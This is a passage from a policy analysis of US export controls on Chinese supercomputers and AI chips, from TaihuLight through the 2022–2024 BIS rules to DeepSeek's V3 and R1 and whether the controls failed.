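The timing suggests that the refusal alone does not explain why TaihuLight used a Chinese processor. Its builder, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology (NRCPC), had installed an earlier supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, in Jinan in 2011. BlueLight already used a Chinese processor, the third generation of the ShenWei family, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*. That chip had 16 cores (separate processing units) and a top speed of about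 140 gigaflops, or 0.14 teraflops. Its successor in TaihuLight, the SW26010, has 260 cores and reaches about 3 teraflops, roughly 22 times the speed. NRCPC had five years to make this advance, and more than three of them had passed before Commerce first contacted Intel.

Even counting from August 2014, NRCPC would have had only 22 months to design a processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them, build the machine and get programs running on it. A project that started in response to the refusal could hardly have finished in that time.

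The refusal also applied to NUDT, which built Tianhe-2 for a centre in Guangzhou, rather than to NRCPC, which built TaihuLight for a centre in Wuxi. BIS left the Wuxi centre off the 2015 list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added it, along with Sunway Microelectronics and a chip design centre in Shanghai, only in April 2021, almost five years after TaihuLight had reached first place.

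The refusal showed Chinese officials that Washington could cut off a flagship project at short notice, which strengthened the case for funding domestic chips. It may have led them to give TaihuLight more money or to finish it sooner, although no public budget or schedule shows that they did. NUDT had a more direct need for a substitute, and it later upgraded Tianhe-2 by replacing Intel's Xeon Phi with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. If the refusal hastened any one chip, it was more likely the Matrix-2000 than TaihuLight's SW26010.

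The refusal may also have decided which Chinese machine ranked first. If the 110 petaflops planned for Tianhe-2 was a score on the ranking's test, the upgraded machine would have beaten TaihuLight's 93. If it was a theoretical peak, the score would probably have been nearer 67, since Tianhe-2 achieved about 61% of its peak. China would have held first place in either case, so the refusal did not change which country led the ranking.

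The supercomputer case therefore only weakly supports the wider claim, made again later in the debate over AI chips, that export controls speed up Chinese chip-making. It does show that China was already developing a working alternative before the controls arrived, which officials could have learned from BlueLight.

### What first place in the ranking measures

The TOP500 ranks computers by LINPACK, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. LINPACK does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so a machine with fast processors can do well on it even if its memory is slow. Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic per number and spend most of their time waiting for data.

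TaihuLight was an extreme case. Its peak was 125 petaflops, according to the blog of the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016), so LINPACK used about three-quarters of its theoretical speed. But its memory was slow for its processing power. Each SW26010 has four groups of cores, and Rupp (2016) put the speed of each group at 765 gigaflops and its memory bandwidth at 34 gigabytes per second. A double-precision number takes eight bytes, so a group can fetch about 4.25 billion numbers a second and must do 180 calculations on each to stay fully busy. A program that does only one calculation per number would run at about 0.6% of peak.

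The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* described TaihuLight as built for very efficient arithmetic. The machine's operators also ran a newer benchmark, HPCG, which depends more on moving data. An analyst would need results like HPCG's, as well as the machine's rank, to judge what TaihuLight could do for climate scientists or weapons designers.

TaihuLight was useful for more than winning rankings. According to Electronics360, Chinese researchers ran three applications across the whole system, and all three became finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award for high-performance computing applications. The machine's work included modelling the earth's climate system and ocean waves. Experts had carefully tuned these programs, so they show what the machine could do at its best but are little guide to its performance in ordinary use.

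A supercomputer's rank also leaves out where its parts came from, just as feature size did in the GAO's estimates of chip-making. Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight both put China first, but only TaihuLight showed that China could rank first without American processors.

### The loss of public data

The next target was exascale computing, or 1,000 petaflops and above. In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named three organisations as the leaders of China's effort: NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added Sugon, the Wuxi institute and three chip companies linked to Sugon, this time with a presumption of denial. BIS also reported that NUDT had kept buying controlled goods after 2015 by using another name and four unlisted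 addresses.

Part of the case against Sugon was that it had publicly acknowledged military customers. Chinese organisations could reasonably conclude that publicity was dangerous. In the early 2020s China stopped submitting its most powerful new machines to the TOP500, though older ones such as TaihuLight remained on the list.

Totals from the list now understate China's computing capacity and so overstate the American lead. BIS, which used China's entries in 2006 to help set the export threshold, has also lost that source. Outsiders have to work from research papers and partial descriptions, which can leave even the number of machines in doubt. Lockwood guesses in *Sunway TaihuLight* that China upgraded TaihuLight in 2021 into a system known as New Sunway. The upgrade would have required replacing every processor and installing 2.6 times as many nodes, the units that make up the machine,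 so Lockwood allows that the two systems may be separate. If they are, an estimate that assumes an upgrade omits a 125-petaflop supercomputer.

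## The October 2022 chip controls and the aim of the largest possible lead

On 7 October 2022 BIS stopped Chinese customers from buying the best AI chips, and Chinese chip makers from buying much of the equipment needed to make them. These limits covered the whole country, whereas in 2015 BIS had refused Intel processors only to particular supercomputer projects.

In the six years before the rule, the US government and outside researchers published several assessments of China's position in AI, but none included an estimate of how much compute China had.

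### Paper counts and an index of AI potential

The White House published one assessment in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan counted articles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural net", the methods behind most modern AI. The number grew sixfold from 2013 to 2015. The United States no longer published the most, whether counting all such articles or only those cited at least once. According to the World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016), the plan's charts show China ahead since mid-2013, with about 350 articles in 2015.

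A keyword count is a poor measure of quality, even when it is limited to papers with at least one citation. The search could also include unrelated work, because education researchers use "deep learning" to mean study that goes beyond memorising. AI researchers publish many of their main results at conferences, where the order was different. At the 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference, researchers at American organisations gave 48.4% of the presentations and those at Chinese organisations gave 20.5%. The White House used its count to argue for better-coordinated research spending and drew no conclusion about exports.

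The conference figures appear in a broader assessment, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford. Ding estimated a country's share of the world total for each of four "drivers" of AI development, then took the simple average of the four shares as an index.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the chip market; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
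| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; conference presentations | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half of America's AI potential. Ding called this a first cut and warned that the proxies were imperfect. Ding could not find comparable figures for data, so used the number of phone users instead.

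Some Chinese executives argued that data mattered most, so Ding calculated how much weight it would need for China to draw level. The answer in the paper is "over four times" the weight of each other driver. The figures in the table give a little over five times.

The result is more sensitive to the choice of investment data. American AI companies received 43.4% of the world's investment between 2012 and 2016 and Chinese ones 6.6%, but in 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48% of funding and American ones 38%. Ding averaged both figures with the number of companies. China's score would be 37% of the American score using only the 2012–16 figure for this driver, and 71% using only the 2017 figure.

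Averaging also hid America's lead in hardware, which mattered most for export controls. America's share of hardware was eight times China's, by far its widest lead among the four drivers. An average treats the drivers as substitutes, so a country with many phone users can make up for having few chips. But if AI developers need all four, the scarcest one holds them back, and a government that wants to slow them should restrict that one.

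### The commission's two generations

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies buy AI chips and had reasons to want both a strong American industry and light regulation.

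Robert Work, vice chair of the NSCAI, put the American lead in advanced hardware at two chip generations, and the commission's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed staying two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. That goal was close to the unwritten practice that officials had described to Congress's auditors twenty years earlier.

The estimate was weak because much of the lead belonged to Taiwan, where TSMC made the most advanced chips. Work admitted this when the report came out, saying in remarks republished by the consultancy WestExec that the United States was "110 miles away" from falling perhaps two generations behind, meaning that China might absorb Taiwan. Other experts gave different estimates even for the combined lead of the United States and its allies. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from the Georgetown University research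 centre CSET, put Chinese production "several generations" behind the state of the art.

The commission thought controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already widely available. It preferred to restrict chip-making machines, especially those used for lithography. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, had explained that these machines were a good target because equipment accounts for as much as 80% of the cost of building a chip factory, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the equipment market.

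The commission wanted the three governments to refuse China two kinds of lithography machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and China had none, because the Dutch government had not let ASML deliver one that SMIC had ordered. Immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, through a film of water to sharpen the image.

That advice went well beyond the two-generation goal. According to the commission, no other machine could mass-produce chips at 28 nanometres or below. A new Chinese factory without either kind of machine would have been limited to about 32 nanometres, five generations behind the 5-nanometre chips of 2020. China already owned many immersion machines, so its existing factories could have made more advanced chips.

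The commission was far more cautious about controlling AI chips themselves. It warned that the harm to American industry from sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors could outweigh the benefits. For the most powerful AI chips, it asked only that sellers report their sales to BIS every quarter and certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses, which was much less than BIS required nineteen months later.

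### Sullivan's change of aim

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for export controls to aim for "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips (which do the calculating) and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

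The new aim requires a less exact estimate of China's position. Suppose the frontier is at 5 nanometres. Under the two-generation practice, officials would approve equipment for 10-nanometre chips and refuse it for 7, so a mistake of one generation would reverse one of those decisions. Officials trying to maximise the lead would refuse both, whether China was one generation behind or four.

Officials still have to estimate how quickly China could replace what they refuse to sell, and whether Japan or the Netherlands would sell it instead. The NSCAI had asked for this kind of analysis, including the cost and time a rival would need to build a domestic alternative. Officials also have to decide what "possible" means. A total ban on chip sales would presumably produce a larger lead than a ban on the best chips, but it would cost American companies more revenue and give Chinese companies more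 customers. Sullivan did not say how much of this loss was acceptable.

An aim without a number is also hard to audit. In 2002 the GAO could compare China's position with the two-generation margin and conclude that the margin had gone. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a lead of any size can be called a success or criticized as too small. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney asked the GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 rule and report by December 2024. The resulting report concentrated on how the Commerce Department had written the rules and helped companies comply.

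Sullivan also argued that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their existing capabilities, as well as keep new technology from them. He said the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

### The October 2022 rule

The government had begun restricting chip sales to China before the speech. On 26 August 2022, it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the A100, its successor the H100, or any future chip roughly as capable as the A100. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk.

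The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned this instruction into a general rule three weeks after Sullivan spoke. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- its performance score was 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on; and
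- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so both give the same score. AI developers mostly use short numbers, so BIS's supercomputer formula, which counts only long ones, would not have measured most of what makes an AI chip valuable.

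The link-speed condition targeted clusters, which the old limits on single computers had failed to stop. Developers train large AI models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Slow links make the chips spend more time waiting, so BIS did not restrict fast chips that were hard to combine.

For chip-making, BIS restricted equipment, parts and services for any factory in China that made:

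- logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors that manufacturers use at those sizes;
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 or more layers; or
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less.

Chinese companies had already reached some of these levels. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and Yangtze Memory announced 128-layer flash memory in 2020. The 2022 rule set the limit one generation below what the two-generation practice would have allowed, at a level SMIC had already reached. The rule could therefore halt or even reverse Chinese progress if SMIC depended on American suppliers for parts and repairs.

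BIS also used two legal powers that reached beyond American exports. One extended the chip limits to products made abroad with American technology, including chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. The other stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories, even when the equipment was foreign. Licence officers were to refuse applications by default for factories owned by Chinese companies, but to judge applications for foreign-owned factories case by case. Wilse-Samson reports in *High Technology Competition* that industry analysts regarded the package as the most comprehensive set of technology controls in a generation.

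BIS justified the rule by how China would use the chips, rather than by how far behind China was. It reasoned that advanced chips let a country build supercomputers and large AI systems, which help its armed forces design weapons, analyse intelligence, plan operations and run autonomous equipment. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, so approving only civilian buyers would not keep the chips from the military. BIS concluded that it had to limit what every Chinese buyer could get. It also cited concerns about surveillance and other human rights abuses.

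The link from large AI systems to weapons is the least certain step in the argument. The best chips matter most for training the largest models, but a drone or a missile may need only a small model running on a chip as old as the F-22's. The argument is stronger for nuclear simulations, which need supercomputers, and for general-purpose models, if these become important to planning or cyberattacks. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, officials were responding more to an expected future use of compute than to a current one.

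### The A800 and the formula of October 2023

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing only the link speed. It announced the A800 for the Chinese market in November 2022, one month after the rule.

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its performance score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit of 4,800, and its links run at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials had evidently set the limits with this chip in mind. For the A800, Nvidia kept the score of 4,992 but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Because the A800 was under the link limit, it needed no licence, even though it was over the performance limit.

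The A800's slower links lengthened training runs by a smaller percentage than they lengthened data exchange. Suppose an A100 spends 10% of a training run exchanging data over its links to other chips and the rest calculating. On an A800 the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so the whole run takes 5% longer. If the exchange originally took 30% of the time, the run takes 15% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by letting chips calculate while they wait for data.

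In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, producing the H800. The H800 had more than three times the performance limit but remained legal to export because its chip-to-chip links were below the bandwidth limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year after the original rule. It announced new rules on 17 October 2023 that were due to take effect on 17 November, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to stop the affected sales at once. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the test and required a licence for a data-centre chip if its score, now called total processing performance, was 4,800 or more. The A800's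 score had not changed, so the chip now needed a licence.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |

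Without a condition on link speed, BIS needed another way to restrict small chips that buyers could join together. It added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, three chips that each score 1,700 would together slightly exceed the A100's score. If each has an area of 200 square millimetres, its density is 8.5, so it needs a licence.

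The density limit also made it harder to trim an existing design. The A800 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04. If Nvidia had slowed it by 4%, its score would have dropped to 4,792 and its density to 5.80, just below both limits. BIS had foreseen this and created a lower tier for such chips. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping them to China so that it could decide whether to require a licence.

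The 4,800 threshold did not rise between 2022 and 2023, although Nvidia's best chip was by then three times as powerful as the A100. BIS had repeatedly raised its supercomputer threshold to match the market. If it leaves a threshold unchanged, the best chip it permits falls further behind the best chip available each year. A score of 4,800 was 96% of the best Nvidia chip's in 2020, 30% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, when the B200 reached about 36,000. BIS could therefore pursue Sullivan's aim by not revising the number, without knowing what Chinese companies could make. It would need to know whether Chinese chips had passed 4,800, because the threshold would then mostly protect Chinese manufacturers from American competition.

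### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone

At the end of August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how manufacturers made them, found that SMIC had produced the phone's main processor at 7 nanometres. The 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories from advancing past 14 nanometres.

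SMIC had reached 7 nanometres before the rule existed. In July 2022 TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since 2021. That chip was small and simple, and it contained little of the memory that makes a phone processor hard to manufacture, so analysts could treat it as an experiment. The phone showed that SMIC could make a complicated chip in large enough quantities for a consumer product.

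The size of the lag depends on which chip one uses to measure it. Khan and Flynn date the industry's first 16-nanometre production to 2014 and its first 7-nanometre production to 2018.

| SMIC product | Year | Industry's first production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 14-nanometre chips | 2019 | 2014 | 5 years |
| Bitcoin chip, 7 nanometres | 2021 | 2018 | 3 years |
| Huawei phone chip, 7 nanometres | 2023 | 2018 | 5 years |

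In mid-2023, an analyst who had missed the bitcoin chip would have thought SMIC was stuck at nine-year-old technology, then revised that to five-year-old technology after seeing the phone. An analyst who had counted the bitcoin chip could instead take the phone as a sign that SMIC needed two more years to get from a simple product to a difficult one.

SMIC used immersion machines instead of EUV machines, printing a single layer of the chip in several passes, each with part of the pattern. This takes more time, and misalignment between passes ruins chips. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines, so the method was well known. The NSCAI had warned in 2021 that the better immersion machines could make chips below 16 nanometres.

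BIS's 2022 rule did not stop ASML from selling those machines to China, because ASML made them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government began to require licences for the more advanced models in September 2023, and in October BIS extended American control to some older models bound for advanced factories through a companion rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) still calls immersion equipment a critical gap in the 2022 controls. It also argues that denying China EUV machines worked, since Huawei's output of AI chips remained a small fraction of what American companies and their allies produced.

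After Huawei's phone appeared, the argument about Chinese chip-making moved from feature size to volume. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". She was defending her own department's rule, but the distinction was sound. Huawei could sell an expensive phone even if many of the chips failed, while AI data centres need very large numbers of much bigger chips. A big chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect, so a factory that makes phone processors with acceptable losses may have to discard most of its AI chips.

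A year later, ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. It quotes Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. The two estimates agree if a generation lasts about two and a half years. In 2002 a generation lasted one and a half to two years, so a two-generation lead was now longer in years.

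The constant gap Hutcheson found does not settle whether the controls worked. SMIC stayed the same distance behind TSMC for a decade, first while it could buy almost any machine except EUV and then for two years under tighter limits. It may have kept pace after 2022 because it had already bought the equipment it needed. If so, the controls' effect would show only when SMIC tried to move to 5 nanometres and then 3.

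### High-bandwidth memory

BIS's next major revision, in December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. An AI chip keeps a model's parameters in HBM and has to read them again for each word or part of a word it produces. If the memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, as the H100's does, the chip can read a 70-gigabyte model at most about 48 times a second. A faster processor would not raise that limit, although the chip can serve several users with each reading.

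The 2022 and 2023 formulas left out memory, so a company could sell China a chip with slow processors and very fast memory. More importantly, they did not stop Chinese chip designers from buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own products. Only three companies made HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2, measured as a stack's speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. The limit covered every kind of HBM then in production, although the bureau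 allowed some sales of slower types under a licence exception. The rule also applied to Korean memory, because the Korean companies used American technology to make it.

BIS also tried to stop China from making its own HBM. It restricted more types of chip-making equipment and changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The 2022 rule had used half-pitch, which manufacturers can measure in different ways. The new definition used memory cell area and the amount of data stored per square millimetre, both of which an outside laboratory can check by opening the chip.

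Memory was a more promising target than 7-nanometre logic had been in 2022, because no Chinese company yet made HBM in large quantities. But Chinese companies could still use HBM they had stockpiled before the rule. The limit also covered only memory sold separately, so HBM could still go to China if it was already mounted on processors that were legal to export. Nvidia's H20, designed to fit under the 2023 limits, remained on sale there. It had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but faster memory.

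## DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and whether the controls had failed

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both models came closer to the American frontier than most observers had expected. DeepSeek trained them on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 chip limits, and put V3's training cost at under $6 million. In late January, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Allen, an analyst at CSIS, reported in testimony to a House committee (*DeepSeek*, 2025) that many commentators took the models as proof that the chip controls had failed.

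Executives' estimates of China's lag in 2024 ranged from almost nothing to three years. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, put China at least two years behind in generative AI, according to Fortune (2024). Eric Schmidt put the gap at two to three years (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). But Alexandr Wang, who ran the American training-data company Scale AI, told a symposium in February 2024 that China had "very meaningfully caught up", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Wang also urged more American investment in AI, from which Scale stood to gain.

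### What V3 and R1 could do

V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek called V3's performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, so V3 was about seven months behind it.

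R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, sampled 16 answers to each, and adjusted the model to make the better answers in each group more likely. In a trial version, this raised accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the finished model with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model:

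| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and most programming but answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

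OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the version in the table in December. On the tests where R1 matched o1, the lag was therefore four months at most, much shorter than V3's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explained in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that this kind of training was new, so a small amount of compute still produced large gains. They expected the gap to widen again as companies spent more on it.

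Later estimates that spring also suggested a short lead. In April, Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) reported Stanford University's finding that Chinese models were near parity with U.S. models on two important benchmarks. In May, Recorded Future, a security company, put Chinese models three to six months behind.

### The training cost of under six million dollars

DeepSeek estimated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published the V3 figures in December 2024 and added the R1 figures in a later version of the R1 paper.

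| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: trial version | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: finished model | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

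The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for V3 from its size and training data, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing. The predicted hours rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

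DeepSeek's report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. This earlier work was substantial. Patel and colleagues wrote that one of V3's main innovations, which stores the model's working memory of a conversation in about 7% of the usual space, took a team several months to develop. The figure also excludes the pay of about 150 staff, some of whom DeepSeek reportedly offered more than $1.3 million.

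A rental price also doesn't show what a company must spend to have the chips. At about $20,000 each, the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have cost about $40 million to buy. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to run. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates, which rest partly on anonymous industry sources. If they are right, V3's final training run used about 4% of those chips.

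Comparing six million dollars with the billions that American companies raise therefore compares the cost of one training run with the cost of a whole business. The October 2026 editorial *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, still made a similar comparison, between R1's "roughly $6 million" and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment in OpenAI's models.

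DeepSeek's saving on V3 is still large when single training runs are compared. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, 11 times V3's total, and performed comparably or worse. Anthropic spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

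The Sonnet figure comes from Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he was writing about a competitor and defending rules that restrict it. He argued that V3 fit the expected trend of falling costs.

Amodei estimates that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also judged V3 to be enough weaker than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted.

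The result depends on his assumptions. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate the expected saving is about fivefold, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $29 million. Sonnet's stated cost of "a few $10M's" could fall on either side of that figure, and Anthropic has not published the exact amount. Compared with Llama, V3 was well ahead of the trend, so either DeepSeek was unusually efficient or Meta was unusually wasteful. Meta had released that model only five months earlier, and even a fourfold yearly trend would predict less than a twofold saving in that time.

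Allen agreed with Amodei that the falling cost was less surprising than a Chinese company being the first to achieve it. American developers already knew some of DeepSeek's methods but had kept them secret, so all of DeepSeek's methods looked new to the public.

### Failure or forced efficiency

Critics concluded both that the controls had failed to restrict DeepSeek and that the controls had forced it to become more efficient. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because the controls could have forced this efficiency only by restricting DeepSeek.

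Some evidence suggests that the controls pushed DeepSeek to innovate. It wrote software that let its chips calculate while they exchanged data, which hid nearly all of the delay from the H800's slow links. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes this as countering restrictions with innovation. But DeepSeek also used only a few of its model's experts at a time, which saves computing on any chip. High-Flyer's engineers also had practice in getting the most from their machines, because trading firms compete on speed. Amodei thought the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

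DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls had no effect.

The same paper on Nvidia's chips doubts that any gap created by controls will last, citing Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from spreading to Europe and America. That precedent is stronger evidence against a permanent lead than against a temporary one. Amodei wanted controls that would work until 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He accepted in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years.

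He argued that DeepSeek made export controls more important. In his view, companies use efficiency gains to train better models with the same money, rather than to buy fewer chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, he thought, but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. On this view, DeepSeek's success with tens of thousands of chips did not show that the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop a company from getting that many.

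Whether efficiency gains strengthen the case for export controls depends on the controls' aim. DeepSeek published its methods, so American and Chinese developers could both use them. A method that doubles what every chip can do leaves the ratio of American to Chinese compute unchanged, so controls meant to preserve America's relative lead remain as useful as before. But it also halves the number of chips needed to reach any fixed level of capability, which weakens controls meant to keep China below such a level.

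Amodei wanted the United States to have a lead over China, partly for safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe. He estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was seven to 10 months behind US models, so this plan depended on the controls lengthening the lead considerably.

### When DeepSeek got its chips

High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any of the chip rules. DeepSeek probably bought its H800s between March and October 2023, while Nvidia could legally sell them to China. V3 came out 14 months after those sales ended.

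V3 was therefore a test of the original 2022 rule and a poor test of the 2023 update. Allen calls DeepSeek's success largely a delayed effect of flaws in the 2022 rule. His government sources said officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and had assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the rule's two limits. Nvidia instead blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips. Former officials told Allen that the mistake was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the correction took another ten months. In the year to October 2023, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion.

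Even a flawless export rule in 2022 might not have prevented V3, because it could not have removed the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer already had in China. The A100 has about a third of the H800's processing performance, and perhaps only a sixth for training V3, because it does not support the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used to speed up training. If DeepSeek had used all 10,000 A100s equally efficiently, it could have completed V3's final run in roughly five to 11 weeks. But it would have had less compute for earlier experiments and might have finished much later.

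Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek's fleet included about 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, so the timing of the controls would not explain them. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls, but Nvidia had an interest in saying so. Allen notes that DeepSeek would have had reason to conceal any H100s. He also thinks DeepSeek's software is good evidence that it used H800s, because engineers with H100s would have had less need to work around slow links between chips.

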